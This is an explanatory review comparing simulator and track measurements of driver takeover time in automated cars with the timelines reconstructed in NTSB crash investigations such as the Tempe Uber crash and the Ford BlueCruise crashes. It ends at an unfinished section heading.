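# Laboratory takeover times compared with evidence from automated-driving crashes

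## Takeover times and crash timelines: what each measures

In research on automated driving, takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control of a car that has been steering and braking by itself. In most experiments, the car gives a signal and the driver responds within a few seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an average of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies.

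Investigations of real crashes, by contrast, have found very late responses or none. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's own driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator in the driver's seat looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). In early 2024, two Fords that were steering themselves ran into stationary cars at highway speed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists no braking or evasive steering by either driver.

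Laboratory takeover times and crash timelines are both given in seconds, but experimenters usually count forward from a signal, while crash investigators count backward from an impact. In a crash, there may have been no signal.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most of the evidence on takeovers concerns Levels 2 and 3.

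At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. SAE calls this supervising, which includes both noticing and correcting the system's errors. The driver is not supposed to wait for an alert.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain roads or weather. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". SAE compares this duty to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. In one SAE example, a radar sensor fails. The system issues the request, then slows but keeps driving for several seconds while the driver gets ready. Takeover experiments mostly study those seconds, which Level 2 does not guarantee.

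An SAE automation level describes how engineers designed the system, regardless of what the person in the seat is doing. In SAE's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Someone in a Level 2 car can therefore behave as if it were a Level 3 car. This is called disengagement from driving, meaning the driver's failure to watch the road or the automation, though engineers also use "disengagement" for switching the automation off. A common explanation is automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually attributed to the system rarely failing. Complacency is inferred from the driver's behaviour, because no instrument in a car records it.

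Test cars fit this scheme badly. According to the NTSB, Uber's system was intended to be Level 4, at which a car needs no human fallback within its operating limits. Yet Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the system, with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* calls such a person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and does not cover testing of Level 1 and 2 features. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, uses "safety operator" for the same job (AVSC, 2019). For a question about human response times, the task matters more than the label. The Tempe crash therefore belongs with the Level 2 cases, because the operator's task was constant supervision.

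### Where an experimenter starts and stops the clock

Suppose a driver in a Level 3 car is reading when the takeover request sounds. The driver has to notice the signal, look up at the road, and understand what is there, such as a stopped lorry or a lane that ends. They also have to put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal, and then brake or steer. These steps overlap, and the driver's hands can easily be on the wheel before they understand the problem.

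The start of takeover time is easy to record in such an experiment because the computer that issues the request also logs the time. Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Liang and colleagues start from a definition in a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), which sets out common concepts for studying drivers in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. Under that definition, takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways.

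Some studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others measure up to the driver's first conscious input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure, partly because putting hands back on the wheel may be little more than a reflex. The second measure is also better for comparison with crashes, since a hand resting on the wheel does not slow a car. However, an input above the threshold does not prove that the driver understands the situation, because a startled driver can turn the wheel well past two degrees.

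Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the start of the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first deliberately steers, brakes or switches off the automation. Liang and colleagues class a press on a manual-driving button as a sign of readiness, but a press that switches the automation off also ends the interval, because it makes the person the driver again.

Two laboratories could run the same drivers through the same scene and publish different takeover times if they stopped timing at different points. The laboratory that stopped when the driver's hands reached the wheel would report the shorter time. Even the longer time ends when the driver begins a manoeuvre, before the car has slowed down or changed lanes.

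For that reason, a takeover time means little without the time budget, which the experimenter sets. This is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would reach the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. If the request comes seven seconds before the car would reach a stopped lorry and the driver brakes after three seconds, four seconds at the original speed remain for the manoeuvre. A driver who takes eight seconds would hit the lorry before braking. Liang and colleagues treat takeover time as the minimum that a sufficient budget must cover.

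All this applies only when the car issues a takeover request. In an unannounced failure, the automation fails or meets a hazard it cannot handle, and gives no warning. This can happen even when the system is working as designed. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the cruise control in the two crashed cars not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because false alarms at that speed could cause sudden, needless braking. The same car can also hand over control with or without warning. Uber's system sounded an early alert before the car left its mapped area, but in an emergency Uber relied on the operator to see the danger unprompted.

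Experimenters can still time the response to an unannounced failure because they script the failure. They start timing when the lane markings vanish or the car begins to drift. With no takeover request to alert the driver, the measured time also includes how long the driver takes to notice the problem, which depends on where the driver was looking beforehand.

### How investigators rebuild the last seconds

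Crash investigators have to establish when the danger began, because no experimenter planned it. The useful measure is the hazard-visible time, which is how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In Tempe, police returned to the road four nights after the crash, at the same hour. One officer, in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at points along the victim's likely path while another drove the crashed car slowly towards her and reported when she came into view. NTSB investigators watched, and separately checked whether anything had blocked the operator's line of sight.

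Seeing a hazard is of no use to a driver who is already too close to stop. The response margin is the longest delay before braking that would still let the car stop short of the hazard. For a stationary hazard that comes into view at distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* and able to brake at a steady deceleration *a* has a margin of

*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

The first term is the hazard-visible time if the car does not slow, and the second is the time the car would take to cover its stopping distance at its initial speed. For example, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) who could see a stopped vehicle from 120 metres away has a hazard-visible time of four seconds. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, the second term is 1.9 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2.1 seconds. A driver who starts braking after three seconds does so before the impact but still crashes,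 at a lower speed. The margin is the figure to compare with a takeover time, provided that both are measured from the same event.

What the driver did in those seconds has to come from records that engineers mostly built for other purposes.

| Record | Hands or feet | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Pedals and steering angle | No |
| Automation log | Only when the driver overrides the system | No |
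| Steering-wheel torque sensor | Hands | No |
| Cabin camera | If in the frame | Yes |
| Gaze record | No | Yes, by zone |
| Phone and streaming records | No | No |
| Sight-distance survey | No | No |

The event data recorder is usually in the module that controls the airbags, and it saves its data when the car's acceleration changes sharply. In the two Fords it kept the last five seconds before the crash. That is enough to show that nobody braked, but the driver may have stopped paying attention well before then. Steering angle alone also cannot show whether the driver or the automation was steering. The NTSB attributed the small steering movements before one of the crashes to the automation holding its lane. In 2024 the US regulator lengthened the required recording from five seconds to 20 but did not require any data on partial automation.

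Automation logs vary widely in how much they record. Uber's covered the whole trip, including what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and when the operator took the wheel. Ford's main automation module keeps data from the two seconds before a crash, and in one of the two cases it recorded no data on the crash. A separate Ford programme, which logs data once a second and sends it to the company, had stopped five and a half minutes before that crash. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help reading the modules, neither its own staff nor the police could have determined whether the automation was on.

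It is harder to reconstruct where a driver was looking than what the driver's hands were doing. Uber's in-car camera ran continuously, so the NTSB could time each of the operator's glances. Her phone was out of view, and only records from video-streaming services established what was playing on it. Such records show that a phone was active but not that anyone was looking at it, so they are strong evidence only when combined with the video.

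The Fords had a driver monitoring system, which uses gaze or steering-wheel torque to infer whether the driver is paying attention. Torque shows that a hand is on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. The gaze record is more informative because it assigned the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield or the central screen, five times a second for the last five seconds. But when investigators had a person in the same model look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded the gaze as directed at the windshield.

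A gaze record can show when a driver looked up during a takeover, and an event data recorder can show when the driver acted. Neither records when, between those two moments, the driver understood the situation. If the driver never acted, there is no takeover time to report, and investigators can conclude only that it would have been longer than the time available.

### Two agencies with different powers

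Most of the American crash evidence comes through two federal bodies. One of them, the NTSB, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to make them. It does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In 2017 it asked for common rules on what automated cars should record in a crash. By 2026 the rules still did not exist, and the NTSB closed its central requests, classifying the responses as unacceptable, and issued new ones.

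The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the agency that could write such rules. It sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can order a manufacturer to recall cars. The agencies may investigate the same event for these different purposes. For example, NHTSA opened its own investigation of the Ford model over the same two crashes, as The Truth About Cars reported in *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*.

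An NTSB report may reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second, but the agency investigates few crashes and tends to choose serious ones. NHTSA collects many more cases in less detail. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes, including those that killed someone or set off an airbag, if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about, and Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a post on an owners' forum. Neither agency's files include drivers who avoided a crash by looking up and braking in time, whereas laboratory studies include successful takeovers as well as failed ones.

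### Two ways to read the gap

The contrast could mean that laboratory times are too short. Volunteers in a simulator may expect something to happen, and ordinary drivers given the same warning might need far longer. Alternatively, the laboratory times may be about right for what they measure, and the problem in the crashes may begin earlier, while the driver's eyes are off the road and nothing prompts them to look back. Laboratory times don't include this period because timing starts at the warning.

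If drivers take over more slowly than the experiments suggest, cars should issue their takeover requests sooner. This wouldn't help a driver who gets no request. That driver needs a car that either detects when they look away from the road or brakes by itself.

The two readings also predict different timelines. If the first is right, crash records should include drivers who heard an alert or looked up with seconds left to respond and still acted too late. If the second is right, most drivers should have looked up only after the response margin had run out, or not at all. Distinguishing between them requires records of both gaze and pedal use, and few crashes have both.

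## Experiments in which the car asks the driver to take over

Most published takeover times come from driving simulators. How well they apply to real roads depends a good deal on what the volunteers expect and whose times the average includes.

### An early experiment at BMW

In 2013 carmakers were still testing cars that would let the driver look away, and engineers did not know how early such a car should ask the driver to take over. Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied this in *Take over!* (2013), using 32 BMW employees with an average age of 28 in a motion-based simulator. Later experimenters copied parts of the study, including its steering and braking thresholds for counting an input as deliberate.

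The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h (75 mph) along a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told the volunteers that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it issued a takeover request. The volunteers did a standardised visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console, with a score graph to keep them absorbed. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel, just as the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. Half the volunteers had a time budget of five seconds and half had seven. They could brake to a stop or steer into the middle lane, which the experimenters had kept empty.

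Drivers with the five-second budget first braked or steered after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with the seven-second budget after 2.89 seconds. (At 120 km/h, a car covers 70 metres in 2.10 seconds.) The seven-second group therefore acted about 0.8 seconds later but still had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. The five-second group braked more often, and three of its drivers stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

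Another group of employees drove the same route manually, with no warning sound. In the five-second version, they responded 1.23 seconds after the crash came into view. Gold and colleagues excluded one driver from that figure for changing lanes before the crash was visible, which left only four. Peak acceleration in the five-second version averaged 6.8 metres per second squared after automated driving and 2.9 in manual driving. In the seven-second version, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8, so two extra seconds did not make up for having looked away. Few of the drivers who changed lanes after a takeover request looked over their shoulder first, so some could have hit a car in the blind spot if there had been one.

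### What 129 studies show together

Many similar experiments followed, most of them after 2015. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 of them, with 4,556 participants, and is the source of the often-quoted average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

The review covers work in English and German, including theses and conference posters. Studies qualified only if they gave a mean or median takeover time and made clear how it was measured. The review excludes 16 papers in which the hazard and the takeover request came at different moments, because it was unclear which one the drivers were responding to, and four in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel. The remaining evidence is mostly about drivers who had their hands off the wheel and received one clear signal. Only five of the included studies used a real car.

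Most studies tested several conditions, and together they supplied 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the conditions differ, not directly how much drivers differ, so the mean plus two standard deviations can't be read as a time that covers nearly all drivers. The mean is also unweighted, so a condition with 20 participants counts as much as one with more than 100.

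Zhang and colleagues analysed these averages in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study that differed in only one way. Then they correlated all 520 averages with 18 features of the experiments, such as the type of warning or the participants' age. Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each feature while allowing for some studies having longer or shorter takeover times overall for other reasons.

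The second method can mislead if used alone. For example, drivers across studies responded sooner when they faced a more complicated decision, but experimenters tended to put the complicated decisions in the urgent scenarios, which would explain the faster responses. Older groups also appeared slower across studies, but the six studies that compared age groups directly showed no consistent difference.

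The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, *T*. Leaving out the error terms and the corrections for missing data, it is

ln *T* = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users)

Each term is added only if its condition applies. For a Level 3 car that sounds an urgent request while the driver is looking at a fixed screen, the terms add up to 0.766, which corresponds to 2.15 seconds. Because the scale is logarithmic, each further condition multiplies the time. Making the request non-urgent multiplies it by 1.59, and having the driver hold the screen multiplies it by 1.26. With both changes, the estimate is about 4.3 seconds.

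The table sets the within-study differences beside the changes that the model gives from the 2.15-second case.

| Change in conditions | Within the same study (seconds) | In the model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| More time, or less urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | Not included |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 | Not included |
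| Sound in the request | −1.41 | −0.51 |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Other road users nearby | +0.49 | +0.43 |

Urgency has the largest effect in the model. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they use the extra time to check the mirrors and settle into a driving position. Some of the effect could be an artefact, since a scenario that ends in a collision after five seconds cannot produce a six-second takeover time. But the BMW drivers who had five seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.34 seconds. Most of them braked well before the limit, so the cutoff does not explain their short times and they were in fact hurrying.

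A handheld device slows drivers because they have to put it down or move an arm before they can steer. Looking at a fixed screen delays them much less, and purely auditory or mental tasks had no clear effect on average takeover time. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the console screen, but with 28 drivers in the analysis they could have missed a moderate one.

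The figures for sound and vibration are less certain than they look, because the within-study comparison of each with a purely visual request rests on five studies or fewer, too few to reach significance on the test that Zhang and colleagues used. In the model, vibration is added to a request that already includes sound, which helps explain why its effect is smaller. It is still plausible that both shorten takeover times, because a driver who is reading can miss an icon.

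Practice affects takeover time more than most features of the warning do. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. Many published averages therefore include drivers who had already taken over once that day, unlike a driver whose car has steered itself without trouble for months.

These experiments are best at comparing conditions. The experimenter chooses the hazard, the task and the moment of the request, so if two otherwise identical conditions produce different takeover times, the cause is known. The experiments therefore provide good evidence of how warnings, tasks and time budgets change the speed of an alerted driver. The measured times are less reliable. Volunteers may hurry less in a simulator than on a road because they are in no danger, while practice makes them faster. Zhang and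 colleagues expect the direction of the effects to carry over to real roads more reliably than the times themselves.

### Slower conditions are also less predictable

In the 397 conditions for which Zhang and colleagues had both a mean and a standard deviation, takeover times varied more between drivers when the mean was longer. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. The BMW experiment showed the same pattern. When drivers had two more seconds available, their average time to the first steering input rose from 2.27 to 3.65 seconds, and the standard deviation doubled from 0.66 to 1.33 seconds.

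This pattern could arise if a condition slowed every driver by the same percentage. If everyone takes 50% longer, a two-second takeover becomes three seconds and a six-second takeover becomes nine, so the gap between them grows from four seconds to six. Takeover times also have a minimum, because nobody can respond instantly, but no natural maximum, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side.

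Designers therefore cannot rely on adding a fixed safety allowance to the average takeover time. A change that adds one second to the average can add several for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The correlation comes from ordinary, awake volunteers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that real crashes may involve extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They state that they cannot determine a safe time budget from their analysis.

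Other researchers have used it for that purpose anyway. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes about 2.72 seconds as the minimum generally thought necessary for a driver to regain control safely. An average cannot be a safe minimum, because some drivers need longer. The paper's own road tests are more useful. When two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping, they asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they would have left the lane. The fastest of the 520 laboratory averages was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for either car's request would almost certainly have been too late.

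### When nothing is urgent

Most of these scenarios are emergencies in which the driver has only a few seconds to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) expected planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, to be far more common, and noted that researchers had hardly studied them. They also reviewed 25 takeover studies. Zhang and colleagues report that the most common time budgets in those studies were three, four, six and seven seconds. The average takeover times for those budgets were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively.

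One experiment tested takeovers in non-emergency conditions. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph in ordinary simulated motorway traffic and received takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers busy with another task took longer.

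The long times are surprising because these drivers could expect another request within a minute. They show how people behave when a request has no visible deadline, but they are poor evidence of what a driver can do in an emergency, since nothing bad happened to anyone who took 25 seconds. The longest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, 19.8 seconds, has a similar explanation, because it comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

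Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should not base the timing of routine handovers on experiments on emergencies. A seven-second budget may be enough for an alert driver facing a stopped car but too short for a driver who would otherwise finish a message and look around before taking over. They also wanted cars to accommodate the full range of drivers rather than the mean or median.

### What later reviews add

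Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025, reach much the same view of averages. They propose that a car should estimate how long its driver will need at that moment and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same time budget. They also argue that once the budget comfortably exceeds what the driver needs, more time adds little safety, and a driver who receives a request very early may take it for a false alarm. For the proposal to work, the car would have to predict each driver's takeover time, and its predictions would have to be especially reliable for slow drivers.

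The examples cited by Liang and colleagues show how much takeover time depends on the situation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, and older drivers were no slower. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, drivers who were reading when they received a non-urgent request took 4.33 seconds if they were in the older group and 3.61 if they were in the younger. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. They treat this difference as a reason to be cautious about simulator results, although the drivers and their tasks may have differed as much as the equipment did.

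A newer meta-analysis by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving. *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, a summary of Sekadakis's doctoral thesis, gives the meta-analysis's regression equation. Each additional second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the average takeover time, and Level 3 adds 0.31 seconds compared with Level 2. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, cuts 0.93 seconds. These effects are in the same direction as the earlier findings, but the effect of the time budget is smaller. Going from five seconds to seven would add only 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds in the BMW experiment.

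Other parts of the equation contradict Zhang and colleagues. In the Athens analysis, an urgent request makes takeovers 2.32 seconds slower, and heavier traffic makes them faster. The results for urgency may differ partly because the two analyses define it differently. Zhang and colleagues classed a situation as highly urgent mainly when the time budget was eight seconds or less, so their urgency effect includes the effect of the budget. The Athens equation has a separate term for the budget, so its urgency term reflects whatever else the urgent experiments had in common.

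Greater watchfulness on busy roads does not explain the traffic result, because Körber and colleagues varied the traffic within a single experiment and found that drivers became slower as it got heavier. A direct test is better evidence than a comparison of studies that differ in many other ways. Within-study evidence is also better for judging the effect of the alert, which takes 4.08 seconds off the average in the Athens equation, about seven times the difference that Zhang and colleagues found within studies. Sekadakis acknowledges that the underlying studies define their measures inconsistently and often fail to report how much drivers varied.

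The Athens work is more convincing on whether a short takeover time indicates a safe takeover. The university's road-safety observatory, NRSO, reports that in the 51 studies shorter times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Sekadakis also tested a new dashboard interface in a simulator. Drivers using it noticed the takeover request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they had fewer close calls. A fast response can mean that the driver was ready, or frightened and short of time.

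### Drivers who crashed or never responded

Takeover time, as usually defined, can be measured even for a driver who brakes too late and hits the obstacle, so the average includes that driver. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator papers. All of them reported takeover times, but only eight reported crash rates. Readers of the other 28 cannot tell whether an average of, say, two seconds was quick enough to avoid a crash.

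A driver who never responds has no takeover time. Researchers can drop that driver from the average, report the case separately, or enter the longest time the scenario allowed. Zhang and colleagues say that the studies they pooled dropped such drivers, which made the published averages too low. They do not estimate the size of the error, and they do not enter a maximum time for these drivers, which would require knowing how many failed to respond in each study.

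*Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, describes a second BMW experiment and reports non-responders separately, so readers can see how excluding them affects the results. Six seconds before reaching a possible hazard, the car asked drivers only to monitor the road. Two seconds later, a pedestrian stepped into the lane or a compressor rolled into it from a roadworks site. Drivers then had four seconds to act, with no further signal. The pedestrian always stopped just short of the car's path, so a driver who did nothing passed within centimetres without hitting the pedestrian.

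Drivers who monitored with their hands off the wheel failed to intervene in 10 of 33 cases, compared with two of 20 for those who kept their hands on it. Every driver in a comparison group that drove manually steered clear of the hazard. Some of the drivers who did not intervene had expected the automation to deal with it.

Drivers who acted took over an average of 2.24 seconds after the hazard became real if they were only watching, and 1.94 seconds if they had their hands on the wheel. The 0.3-second difference was not statistically significant. Counting the 12 missing responses as four seconds each raises the averages to 2.77 and 2.15 seconds and doubles the difference to about 0.6 seconds. This is still a minimum, because a driver who had not acted after four seconds might have needed six, or might never have acted.

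## Experiments in which the driver gets no warning

A takeover request interrupts whatever the driver is doing, and in most experiments it sounds just as the hazard appears, so the driver only has to look up to find it. A driver in a Level 2 car cannot count on that help, and neither could Uber's test operator. An experiment with an unannounced failure therefore resembles the crashes more closely, because the driver has to find the hazard unaided and realise that the car will not deal with it.

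Researchers usually call a failure that comes without warning a "silent failure". Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, argue that silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than failures with a takeover request, although most research concerns requests. They cite the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 as examples. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, use the term more narrowly, for a system that is not working as intended. They use "system limitation" for an obstacle that the manual says the car cannot detect, although the driver gets no warning in either case.

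### Half an hour of faultless driving, then an obstacle

In the fullest test of this kind, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) studied 106 Volvo employees at AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. None of the employees developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Two test leaders rode along, one as a backup driver, and there was no other traffic.

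After 30 minutes the lead car swerved around a stationary object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The XC90 was then about three seconds from hitting it. Victor and colleagues put the distance at about 20 metres, but a car at 70 km/h covers 58 metres in three seconds, so the 60 metres given by Pipkorn and colleagues for the same event is more plausible. Drivers could have glimpsed the object several seconds earlier, from a crest in the road, before the lead car hid it again.

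In the first experiment, the experimenters told 30 drivers to supervise the car, keep their hands off the wheel and leave their phones alone. Nothing then reminded the drivers to watch the road. Every driver looked away from it for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, with the driver looking at the centre of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

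Nobody could crash in that experiment, because the XC90 braked automatically two seconds before impact. Six drivers steered away, but only one did so before the braking began. The automatic braking probably makes the group look more passive than it was, since most drivers in the later experiments also waited until the last two seconds to act.

In the second and third experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second read a two-page manual that described the car's limits and made them responsible for safety. If a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or mostly looked away over a 12-second period, a message on the instrument display told them to look ahead. The very long glances disappeared. But halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers let it. It eventually steered back by itself, which may have strengthened their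 belief that it could cope. Five of the 16 later hit the rubbish bag.

In the third experiment, 60 drivers first had half an hour of training, which covered obstacles that the car would not detect. Half of them also got reminders whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. Nine of the 30 drivers with these extra reminders hit the obstacle, as did seven of the 30 without them. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that having hands on the wheel helped.

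Across the two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The exact rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%), but it matters less than the fact that so many drivers crashed despite training and regular reminders.

### Where the drivers were looking and what they expected

The five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the third, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during those five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

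Pipkorn and colleagues found from the video that 75 of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Almost all of those who crashed were facing the obstacle when they hit it. A forward gaze, like the one recorded for the driver in the Philadelphia Ford crash, therefore does not prove that a driver was about to act.

Afterwards, the drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed averaged 6.24 and the others 3.84. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver had expected the car to stop and recalled that "when I was going to brake it was too late". Another reasoned that the car would brake for the obstacle because it had braked for the lead car throughout the drive. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said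 they had expected the automation to act.

Drivers who have just hit an inflatable car have a reason to say that they trusted the automation, and Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the ratings. The timing of the drivers' actions is better evidence than their answers, although only one person coded it from the video.

Drivers with high and low trust both first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before it and the median high-trust driver 1.10 seconds before it. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, which fits their explanation that they had noticed something but were waiting for the car to respond. Late noticing may also have contributed, since high-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided the obstacle, but this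 difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

If takeover time is measured from when the obstacle came back into view, about three seconds before impact, the median is roughly 1.1 seconds for low-trust drivers and 1.9 seconds for high-trust drivers. Both are below the 2.72-second average after a takeover request. These drivers were already watching the road, and the obstacle was close.

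The medians do not show how many drivers responded too late or not at all. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed. Eleven of these began to steer too late, and the other 10, or 13% of all the drivers, neither steered nor braked.

Drivers also had little time to respond. At 70 km/h, a driver who first sees an obstacle 60 metres away and can brake at 8 metres per second squared must start braking within about 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A typical high-trust driver took nearly that long to act and could then avoid the obstacle only by steering. This was easy on an empty track, but in traffic the next lane might have been occupied.

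In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier at the inflatable car than at the less conspicuous rubbish bag, and more of them steered in response to it (29 of 30, against 25 of 30). The number of crashes was the same, however, with eight drivers hitting each object.

### The same obstacle after a takeover request

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the scenario with the inflatable car and 48 other Volvo employees. This time 33 of them rode in a car that appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. They could read or use a phone. The car issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. Drivers had to hold down two buttons to take control.

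The other 15 drivers steered while adaptive cruise control kept their distance from the lead car, and they received no warning. The study therefore compares drivers with and without a takeover request in the same scene, although the two groups also had different tasks beforehand.

Nobody crashed. The table sets this result beside the two earlier experiments in which a crash was possible.

| What the car did | Preparation or warning | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
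|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Manual, no warning | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Steering and speed | Training, no warning | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Steering and speed | Training, no warning | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Steering and speed | Training and hands on wheel, no warning | Car | 5 of 15 |
| Steering and speed | Training and hands on wheel, no warning | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Speed only | No warning | Car | 0 of 15 |
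| All driving until the request | Request 9 seconds ahead | Car | 0 of 17 |
| All driving until the request | Request 18 seconds ahead | Car | 0 of 16 |

In the earlier experiments, eight of the 30 drivers who encountered the inflatable car hit it. At that rate, about nine of the 33 drivers who received a request would have crashed. The request gave them time to put their hands on the wheel and take control before the lead car swerved, and it left little doubt about who was driving. All but one said afterwards that they had understood the need to act.

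But the lack of a request cannot fully explain the earlier crashes. The drivers using adaptive cruise control had no request either, and at the earlier rate four of the 15 would have crashed. Instead, they responded fastest once the lead car began to swerve, starting to steer after an average of 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for drivers who had received the later request and 0.65 seconds for those who had received the earlier one. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza point out that the adaptive cruise control drivers were already steering and had no reason to expect the car to steer for them. The comparison with the 2018 results is less reliable than one from a single randomised experiment because different people took part, but the track, obstacle and pool of employees were much the same.

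It was also partly by chance that no driver crashed after a request. Three drivers who had 18 seconds' notice took 10 seconds or more to switch the automation off. One of them had both feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With only nine seconds' notice, all three would probably have acted too late.

In the studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues, a takeover request saved 0.58 seconds on average. That figure cannot measure the larger benefit to a driver who, without a request, would have watched the car hit the obstacle without intervening.

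### Steering and braking failures in simulators

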